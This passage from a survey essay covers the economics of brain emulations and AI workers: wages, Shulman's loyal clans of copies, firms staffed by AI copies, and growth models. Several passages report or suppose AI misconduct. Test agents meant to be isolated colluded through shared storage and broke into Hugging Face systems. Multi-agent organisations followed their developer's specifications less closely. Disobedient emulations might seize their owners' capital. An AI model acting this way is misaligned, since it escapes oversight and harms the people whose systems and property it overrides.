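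Hanson also asks critics to consider such a future from its inhabitants' point of view. In a passage the guide quotes, he writes that foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. Before people "disown" their descendants, he says, they should find out what those descendants enjoy and take pride in. He grants that someone who does this may still reject them without being wrong. The comparison supports patience with unfamiliar customs, but it applies only if the descendants have experiences, so it does not apply to Bostrom's outsourcers if they feel nothing.

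### Facts and values

Whether copies would be conscious is a question of fact, but nobody knows how to settle it. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson bases his whole book on the assumption that emulations are as human as anyone. When Caplan called the result a horror, Hanson replied on Econlib that only people who share Caplan's view of which creatures count would see it as one. Caplan and Bostrom both take seriously the possibility that the workers would be unconscious, but they judge it differently, because Caplan expects rich humans to remain and enjoy what the workers make, while in Bostrom's Disneyland nobody remains to enjoy it.

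Whether play, affection and good moods raise output is also a factual question, which researchers could test by comparing copies that differ in a single trait. The results would not settle whether a trillion modest lives are better than a billion rich ones. Hanson gives weight to the lives that a limit on copying would prevent. In a comment under *Superintelligence 18*, he described universal abundance with strict population control as abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. Someone who thinks that never existing deprives nobody will reject that description, even if they accept all of Hanson's economics. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that any verdict on the era depends on the criteria one uses.

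Shortened lives raise a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to replace digital minds often, since a newer model may earn more on the same computer. A deleted mind could have mature abilities and be capable of living for centuries, yet be only weeks old. If dying early is a serious loss, an economy of such minds contains enormous loss, however pleasant the weeks were. But if only the total amount of good experience matters, replacing one happy mind with another is no loss.

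### More well-being from fewer resources

Low pay might still support a very good life if well-being required few resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, before counting any difference in its quality.

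Digital minds may be capable of much more pleasure than humans. Hunger limits the pleasure people take in food, and boredom wears down most other pleasures. Evolution may also have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal matters as much. Designers of digital minds could remove these limits. A digital mind could be even easier to satisfy on theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants. It might want only that someone press a certain red button once, though many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a wish makes a life good.

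Shulman and Bostrom show that designers could make digital minds very happy at little cost, but competition may not reward them for doing so. An owner who can make a worker blissful for a cent an hour will still save the cent if bliss adds nothing to output. But the low cost weakens the case that competition must drive out kind treatment. If giving a worker a good life adds only a small fraction to the hardware rent, a modest subsidy or a few generous owners could pay for a great many good lives. The same efficiency would let careless or cruel owners cause suffering more cheaply than ever.

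Super-beneficiaries create a difficulty for humans even if the copies do well. Maximizing total well-being would mean giving the copies all resources and letting humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 percent of resources. This would produce about 99.99 percent as much total well-being as giving the copies everything. Ordinary human interests might do more than 90 percent as well as if humans kept everything, because the economy would be much larger than today's.

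People who disagree about the value of copies could therefore accept the same division, provided it lasted. To preserve it, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who pass that motive on to the minds they design.

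## Shulman's case that groups of copies would act as one

Hanson's wage argument assumes that emulations "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", as he puts it in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour copies that do organise. He expects it to produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims. Such groups might be able to build the singleton that Bostrom thinks is needed to control competition.

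### What a clan gains if its members accept deletion

People work much better when they aren't tired, distracted or bored. A clan could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start every short task with a copy from that moment. Each copy would end when its task was finished, like Hanson's spurs.

Suppose an emulation works at its peak for one hour a day, at half that rate for seven more, and rests for sixteen. In 24 hours of computer time it does the equivalent of 4.5 peak hours. A series of fresh copies would do 24, more than five times as much. Shulman expects gains of this order for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the clan could let one copy learn what the job requires, save it again, and use copies of it for the remaining pieces. Frequent saving looks feasible, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to store an archive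 copy at least every five minutes of their own time.

The gain from peak states comes only once. Shulman thinks experiments with training matter more, because their results accumulate. A clan could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so only a clan willing to delete such copies could try many alterations.

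If training methods made copies' productivity vary with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best of a thousand copies would be about 16 percent above average. Ten rounds of selection would more than quadruple productivity if every round gained as much, though the gains would presumably shrink. Some methods would work only on the clan's own mind, so rivals could not use them.

A clan could check loyalty in a similar way. It could test one emulation exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and then copy it. Each copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, so after a short time the clan would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state.

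Some people might agree to this because they believe a person survives in an identical copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even someone who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about one another.

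The survey is weak evidence that copies would accept deletion, as a clan needs them to. The person in the machine has a successor who remembers everything, but when a copy is deleted after an hour's work, none of the remaining copies remember that hour.

### Why small gains matter at subsistence

When wages are 50 dollars an hour and hardware rent is 2, an emulation that is 10 percent less productive than its rivals still earns 45 dollars and can pay its rent. At subsistence, ordinary emulations earn exactly the 2 dollars they need for rent. If a clan then finds a training method that makes its copies 10 percent more productive, it can supply the same work for 1.82 dollars. Once it charges less than 2, ordinary emulations can't pay for their computers, and the clan takes over the trade.

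Shulman's earlier blog post *"Evicting" brain emulations* describes a Google server farm filled with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. Then a new programming language replaces the one they know, copies of Bob who have learned it offer to work for less, and the Alices face eviction. Nobody would pay to retrain millions of Alices one by one. Since work would keep requiring new skills, most emulations could expect their lineage to be replaced before long.

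### One clan and two rival clans

A clan that improves its copies has to recover the cost of its experiments. If the improved copies compete with each other, the price of their work falls to 1.82 dollars and customers get the whole benefit. Patents and copyrights might help, but Shulman thinks piracy would be unusually tempting because emulated labour would be a much larger part of business costs than software is now. A clan with shared aims could keep the price higher by making fewer copies, and it would not need courts to enforce this because its members would not want to undersell it.

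Suppose 1,000 workers in a trade earn 50 dollars an hour, and the price of their work halves whenever their number quadruples, as in the earlier example with land. Computers cost 2 dollars an hour no matter how many the factories make, and only one clan has the necessary skill. The table shows what happens if its copies compete, if they act together, and if a second clan of equal skill arrives.

| Who supplies the work | Price per hour | Copies at work | Total profit per hour |
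|---|---|---|---|
| One clan, whose copies compete with each other | $2.00 | 625,000 | $0 |
| One clan that limits its numbers | $4.00 | 156,250 | $312,500 |
| Two clans that each fix their numbers in advance | $2.67 | 352,000 | $234,000 |
| Two clans that undercut each other's prices | $2.00 | 625,000 | $0 |

A single clan makes the most money, $312,500 an hour, by running a quarter of the copies that free competition would produce. It could spend that money on research or on leisure for its members.

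With two clans, each could charge 4 dollars and make half of the 312,500 dollar profit. But if one cut its price to 3.90, it would win all the customers and make nearly all of that profit. The other clan has the same incentive, so they may undercut each other until neither makes a profit. They do better if computers take a long time to order, because then neither can expand quickly enough to take the other's customers.

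The clans might also learn not to compete. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. They also note that AI agents that can read each other's source code could sometimes cooperate even if they deal only once. Two clans that could read each other's code might therefore keep the price at 4 dollars without merging.

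A price of 4 dollars is also possible only if nobody outside the clans can do the work for less. In the training example, ordinary emulations would return to the trade if the price rose above 2 dollars, so the improved clan could keep at most 18 cents per hour of ordinary work. Over the whole trade, that is still about 114,000 dollars an hour, enough to pay for a good deal of research. Restraint lets a clan profit from its lead over the next-best supplier, but it can keep pay far above hardware rent only where that lead is large or rival clans collude. Hanson's wage rule already includes a small margin of this kind.

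### From clans to a singleton

Like Bostrom, Shulman expects a country that restrained its emulations to fall behind one that did not. He adds that superorganisms would have a military advantage. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would not attack, but a superorganism might see the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members as factories built more computers.

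A clan copied from one loyal official could also staff a state's army, police and bureaucracy, and assign a separate copy to watch each resident outside the clan. Shulman points out that such a state could use this power to protect a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

Two states of this kind might want to ban a dangerous technology without trusting each other to obey. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from both ruling clans:

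- The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all members can check what its sensors show.
- Each member can raise the alarm independently, but messages must be short and public, so nobody can hide secrets in them.
- The team regularly returns to its saved state, which erases what it saw.

A country could then admit inspectors without revealing its defences to its rival. If enough clans took part, the same arrangement could enforce rules everywhere, making it a singleton.

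Clans would have a strong reason to join a singleton. At subsistence, a clan that refuses a change that could cause insanity or alter its values may lose everything to a clan that accepts it. A singleton could end this race. Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, which would lower the risk Bostrom sees in competition but raise the risk he sees of a bad regime that lasts. The race might also have changed the clans' values before the singleton formed. Shulman therefore wants people to select, test and shape the first emulations carefully. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, would bring its own dangers.

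The inspection scheme relies heavily on secure computers. If one side could corrupt the inspector program or the hardware running it, that side could control what the other side's inspectors reported. Copying would also spread any hidden flaw in the original inspector to every team.

The post about eviction makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on a treaty. For humans to keep their wealth, millions of Alices must let the owners of their computers switch them off. Emulations that are less obedient will probably seize the owners' capital. But if emulations are that obedient, somebody could use equally obedient ones to create a singleton. Hanson had already doubted that copies would cooperate well enough to form strong cartels, asking in a passage the post quotes, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?"

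### Hanson's reply

Hanson's main objection, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, a million copies may all want their clan to prosper but send too many workers to the same city because none knows what the others have decided. A reader of the post added that some shared values make cooperation harder. If every copy puts herself first, for instance, their interests conflict.

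Hanson observes that successful species and organisations enforce loyalty mostly on a small scale, more within a firm than within a nation. He thinks Shulman imagines values as a small file that a clan can store separately from the rest of the mind. But when the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Evolution has also long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as their mental agility.

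Varied work also makes it harder for a clan to rely on one template. If the clan keeps returning to that template, it loses much of what its copies learn on the job. It could let them adapt to different jobs, but there may be no easy way to merge their knowledge into a single mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. Shulman's clan could keep a separate template for each job, as his method for longer tasks suggests, but it would then have to check each template's loyalty.

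Hanson also thinks clans could get most of the same gains from property, contract and trade. An emulation can agree before copying that the copy's life will end when it can no longer support itself. Accepting such a deal peacefully demands less of people than devotion to a clan. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect against theft or enslavement by other clans, and using the same system among their own members would cost little.

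Hanson's reply is less convincing about eviction, because an emulation that is about to end has little to lose by breaking its contract. It is stronger on scale. Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation would do a whole range of tasks and would therefore coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. In *The Age of Em*, clans negotiate over labour as units and discourage their members from competing, while firms and cities try to suppress clan favouritism. Clans of that size are enough for Shulman's argument about prices, but his argument for a singleton also needs the joint inspections between clans, which Hanson's reply does not discuss.

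### Firms staffed by copies of one AI

In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman applied his argument to any software that could replace human workers. Economists and writers have recently asked a similar question about firms staffed by copies of one AI. Their theories partly support Shulman, but the evidence from existing systems mostly favours Hanson.

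Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI. The copies would have no private interests to pursue at the firm's expense. A central AI would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they learned, through summaries or direct changes to its own network. If this worked, it would remove Hanson's objection about merging. Patel gives the essay only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Hadfield and Koh likewise think the usual limits on a firm's size, such as slow communication and shirking employees, seem to come from human nature and may not apply to AI.

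Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this idea into a model. In their main example,

output per worker = q · e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of workers, q is their competence at the firm's tasks, and c is how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of dealing with more colleagues, as long as c is below 1. The best size for a firm is then 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1. That gives 6 workers if c is 0.75, about 43 if it is 0.96, and 174 if it is 0.99. Greater competence raises output but leaves the best size unchanged.

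If c rises above 1, every additional worker makes the others more productive, and a single AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market. This firm resembles Shulman's superorganism, except that it makes no profit, because Imas and colleagues assume an outsider could always offer to replace the whole industry. Size alone therefore gives the firm no power over prices.

The same model supports Hanson's point about varied work. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 because her weaker skill limits her, and a writer with the opposite scores has the same competence. A team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. If an AI matches the average person working alone, a team of its copies has a competence of about 1.7 however many the firm runs, because they all have the same weaknesses.

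Current AI agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information in handovers or worked at cross purposes. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Models have improved a lot since those 2025 results, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

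Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a shared storage area and exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. About 700 of the agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It also seems unsafe to test one copy and trust the group. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with a consultancy and a software team built from the same model. The organisations did better work but followed the developer's specified behaviour less closely. Different instructions can also divide copies. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. Neither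 can be sure whether the other is a partner or a rival, so each protects itself.

Patel doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies tend to make the same mistakes, which then don't cancel out. A firm of copies may therefore need that correction more than most firms do. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will enlarge some firms and shrink others, depending on how fast knowledge in their field goes out of date.

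Trade may be useful even inside a single system. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes a project at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money based on what they contribute. Over time the agents take on specialised roles. Much as Hanson would expect, the researchers chose to coordinate the agents through a market instead of giving each one direct orders.

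## The case that scarce tasks keep wages up or growth slow

Hanson and Bostrom both assume that digital minds can do every job in the economy. Several economists accept that owners could copy software workers, but they expect there will still be tasks that need a person or that nobody can speed up. These tasks could keep wages high or growth slow.

High wages and slow growth don't always go together. If work that only people can do limits output, growth is slow and the people who do that work are well paid. If land or minerals limit output, growth is also slow, but wages fall. Wages and output can both grow fast if investors add machines faster than machines take over tasks.

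### When people run out of tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is software that can do every task a human can. In their model, machines can handle more complex tasks each year, and new occupations add no new tasks because they only recombine old ones. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

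Different tasks are complements, but within a task that machines can do, people and machines are perfect substitutes. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and general technology is set to 1, their equation for output becomes

Y = 1 / (Φ² / K + (1 − Φ)² / L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. The table applies it to an economy with ten machines per worker.

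| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers at first. When machines do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and more of everything gets done. Once machines can do more than 70 percent of tasks, wages fall because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. At 91 percent, some people have to take jobs that machines also do, and from then on a person earns what a machine earns, even though 9 percent of tasks still need a human. If tasks are harder to substitute for each other, wages fall later and more suddenly. In Korinek and Suh's example with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, wages climb until machines can do about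 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent.

Building more machines postpones the fall in wages, because it makes the tasks left to people more valuable. If the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the numbers that Korinek and Suh chose, the stock of machines can grow by up to 18 percent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries. If it shrinks by 9 percent a year, wages grow by 18 percent. Faster automation slows wage growth, which drops to 12 percent if the share shrinks by 12 percent a year. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages fall to a machine's earnings and stay there. The 18 percent limit on machine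 growth is only an illustration, since reaching it requires people to reinvest more than half of output.

Rising wages may also go to fewer and fewer people. In a version of the model where workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more while everyone else earns the same as a machine.

If task complexity has a limit, for instance because a human brain can do only so much computing, machines eventually take over every task and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

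If a digital mind can do all the work of a human mind, then by definition none of that work requires a human. The hopeful case, in which wages rise forever, therefore depends on engineers not building such minds for every task, or on society not letting them do every job.

A fixed factor makes workers worse off. Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply that receive 10 percent of income. Each additional machine then adds less to output, so investors eventually stop adding them, and automation outpaces investment even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 a person earns no more than a machine. Without a fixed factor, a machine brings in 50 cents a year for each dollar invested, but with one its return falls to 14 cents, which just covers wear and the owner's impatience. The wage falls with it.

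If machines also do research, wages can rise again even after they have fallen to a machine's earnings, because better technology keeps raising those earnings. Korinek and Suh think scarce resources will probably limit this growth too in the end.

### A wage measured in computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food and logistics. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. As computing expands, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because the computing is more valuable elsewhere.

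For a worker who competes with machines, the wage settles at

W = A · C

where C is the computing needed to replace her in the most computationally demanding work she can do, and A is the output that one more unit of computing adds. No employer would pay her more, since computing would be cheaper. Competition stops employers from paying less, since hiring her frees computing for other uses. People in purely human jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, or a machine would already have the job.

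Suppose one unit of computing can replace any one of a country's 100 million workers, and each unit adds 40,000 dollars of output a year. Each worker then earns 40,000 dollars a year, or 4 trillion for all workers. When the country has 100 million units of computing, output is 8 trillion dollars and workers receive half. When it has 9.9 billion units, output is 400 trillion and workers receive 1 percent, although each still earns 40,000 dollars. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for one human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers at their peak. By these estimates, the world's brains together still perform far more operations than its computers, but one estimate of the long-run limit for computers is 10^54.

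In Hanson's growth model, by contrast, wages fall by 35 percent a year as computers get cheaper, because computers multiply faster than the factories and land they use, so each one adds less to output. In Restrepo's model, output is proportional to computing, so each unit of computing always adds the same amount. He can assume this because he counts energy, and the physical work that computers direct, as part of computing. He also assumes that programs eventually stop becoming more efficient. A program that halves the computing needed to replace a worker also halves her wage, and the price of AI work is still falling fast. Both assumptions favour workers, so a stable wage seems too optimistic as a forecast.

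Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. But his economy before AGI has no computing at all, so the proof doesn't rule out a fall below present wages. In the table above, the final wage of 1 also equals the wage in an economy without machines, yet workers have lost almost four fifths of their peak earnings. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the zone would have to compete with machines for land or energy. He argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that helps workers only if they own land.

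How suddenly automation hurts workers depends on what limits it. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when doing so is profitable, and wages change gradually. If firms have spare computing and are waiting for better programs, a breakthrough can cut an occupation's pay abruptly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the assumption that enough computing can do every essential task, and argues that human labour keeps its role if some essential physical task is an exception.

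In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that pay falls only for work that firms can measure. Pay for that work drops towards the cost of computing, however much training or prestige it used to involve. People's time for checking machines' work stays scarce. A program might draft a contract in seconds, but the client still wants someone who understands it and will pay for any mistakes. Work that people value for status or human connection also keeps its price.

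Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because the systems miss the same errors. But their account also gives two reasons to doubt that many people could earn a living by checking. First, firms that automate junior jobs stop training the experts who would do the checking later. Second, when checking costs too much, firms have an incentive to sell unchecked work, so a checker can charge no more than customers think her assurance is worth.

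### What comparative advantage guarantees

Korinek and Juelfs deny that comparative advantage will protect human wages. To see the argument they reject, suppose a digital mind with a robot body can draft 100 pages of contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can draft 5 pages or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 pages of drafting for each meal it cooks and she gives up only 2.5, so she should cook. Her two meals free 12 minutes of the machine's time, in which it can draft 20 pages, four times what she could have drafted herself.

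So she has useful work, and both sides can gain from trade. Comparative advantage determines which job she should take, but whether she can live on the pay depends on how scarce machines are. If machines are plentiful enough to cook most of the economy's meals, a meal sells for the rent on the six minutes of machine time needed to cook it. She cooks two meals an hour, so her hour is worth 12 minutes of machine time. If a machine rents for 2 dollars an hour, she earns 40 cents. If machines were so scarce that one rented for 500 dollars an hour, she would earn 100 dollars for the same meals. Even the 40 cents assumes that hiring her costs nothing extra. An employer who has to spend 50 cents an hour on insurance and a place to work will not hire her.

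Restrepo explains why machines would not leave bottleneck work such as cooking entirely to people, so meals would not keep getting more expensive as the economy grew. In trade theory, a country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods instead of specialising, and its costs set the prices. Similarly, a machine economy that keeps growing needs more meals than a fixed number of people can cook, so machines cook the rest and their costs set the price of a meal.

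### Work that customers want from a person

The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to keep raising the value of human work. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, he says that smart machines "will always be complements and not substitutes", though whom they complement will change. A doctor's description of her job had sounded to him like the work of a therapist, friend and motivational coach, which he did not expect machines to replace. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and employ others as what he calls personal servants, who would "also earn a fair amount".

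In *Tyler On Robots*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks the first statement sounds silly but Cowen is basically right about humans. He takes Cowen to mean that rich owners of machines will enjoy having human servants. If so, production wouldn't require the servants, and wages would depend on the tastes of the rich and on how many people wanted to serve them. Hanson also objects that Cowen expects gradual change, whereas emulations would make some of it sudden.

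Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human for long. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs", but suspect that many would be reserved only for a while. Human judges would be hard to defend once machines were shown to be fairer, and a robot priest might become hard to tell from a human one. Professional sport seems safer, because its audience pays to see what people can do.

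As with the reserved jobs in Hanson's 1998 model, pay for such work can keep up with output if customers keep spending a constant share of their income on it. A government could also create the scarcity deliberately. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, in an economy that would otherwise automate everything in 20 years. It intervenes from year 14, and wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. But the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. By that point, a small tax on a fully automated economy would pay people more than their protected jobs do, if the government could collect it.

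### Why a few slow tasks can hold back output

Suppose a contract takes an hour to draft and an hour for a person to review. Software that drafts a hundred times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to just under 61, and instant drafting would cut it to 60. Faster drafting can therefore at most double the number of contracts the reviewer completes.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy and call the slow tasks weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

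(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table shows the multiple for that value and two higher ones.

| Share of GDP that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all pay, as a stand-in for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
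| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by only 19 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be just as productive there, output would rise by about 78 percent. The choice of σ matters even more, and at 1 or above the gain has no limit. The gain in every column also becomes infinite when the share reaches 100 percent, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

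These are one-time gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimate the effect of past automation. They find that if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The evidence is less solid than the precise figure makes it look, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

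They then simulate an economy in which machines also help to produce ideas. If machines keep improving as they have in business generally, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. Workers' share of income then rises towards 100 percent.

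In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why weak links might not last. In its model, machines improve as they accumulate data, and they improve as fast at the next task to be automated as at the tasks they already do. Automation eventually becomes complete even though tasks are complements.

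Tasks that are hard to automate may also slow AI research itself. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. More capable AI alone also can't keep progress accelerating. Programs must become cheaper to run as well, so that laboratories can run more automated researchers, which has the same effect as growth in the number of human researchers.

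Digital minds able to do any human job would remove the weak links in human work, but others would remain, such as land, energy, construction times and laws. Cowen emphasises these limits. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he argues that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more, and lists energy, regulation, data, slow institutions and human stupidity. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he adds the "cost disease" described by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, in which sectors whose productivity lags take up a growing part of the economy. Much of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, and he expects these to adopt AI slowly. According to a description of one of his talks, reposted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon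 Valley pundits* (2026), AI would raise growth from about 2 percent to 2.5 percent.

This argument is strong for the next decade in a country like the United States. It is weaker for a world of competing digital minds, because laws and habits differ between countries and, as Hanson told Caplan, whoever removes the obstacles first could pull far ahead. Everyone faces the same problem with land and energy, though.

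The dispute is much more about economics than about computers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces it largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

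### What American figures can show

Labour received 65 percent of the income of American private business in 1950, 67 percent in 1975 and 2000, and 58 percent in 2023, according to the capital shares that Jones and Tonetti take from official accounts. The nine-point fall since 2000 is in the direction Restrepo predicts, but software that can do a wide range of professional work cannot explain most of it, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. A lower share also need not mean lower pay. In the table of tasks and wages above, the wage rises from 3.3 to 4.7 while labour's share falls from 91 to 65 percent.

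The productivity record favours weak links somewhat more. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's observation that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. This is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without transforming the economy. But people still did most of the work, so it is weak evidence about the effect of machines that can do all of it.

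Another few years of steady figures would not settle the matter either. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, labour's share eventually goes to zero, to 100 percent or to somewhere near its present level, depending on whether machines can ever do the last tasks. Growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Korinek and Suh's simulations all start with labour receiving 66 percent of income, but wages rise forever in one and collapse after about three years in another.

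## How fast computing hardware is growing and what it costs

Researchers cannot yet tell from wage and growth statistics which of these models is right. But they can already measure how fast the number of computers is growing and how fast computer prices are falling, and the models depend on both.

### Computing power and computing per mind

The number of digital minds that can run at the same time is

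N = C / c

where C is the computing power available to run them and c is the computing power each one needs. If nobody learns to run a mind on less, the population can grow only as fast as the supply of computers.

Suppose the world has enough computing power for 10 million digital minds, and that power grows 2.5-fold a year, about its recent rate. The table shows how much depends on c under these assumptions.

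| Computing needed per mind, each year | Growth in number of minds per year | Minds after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | 7.5-fold | 4.2 billion |
| Stays the same | 2.5-fold | 156 million |
| Doubles | 1.25-fold | 20 million |
| Triples | Shrinks by 17% | 6 million |

The first row assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a given model to a third each year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (*From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind, 2026) consider this rate conservative. The last two rows are possible even while algorithms improve, because owners may use the computing they save to run larger, better minds instead of more of them. Genewein and colleagues also note that AI research and large simulations could take up much of the new computing power.

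### Counting the chips

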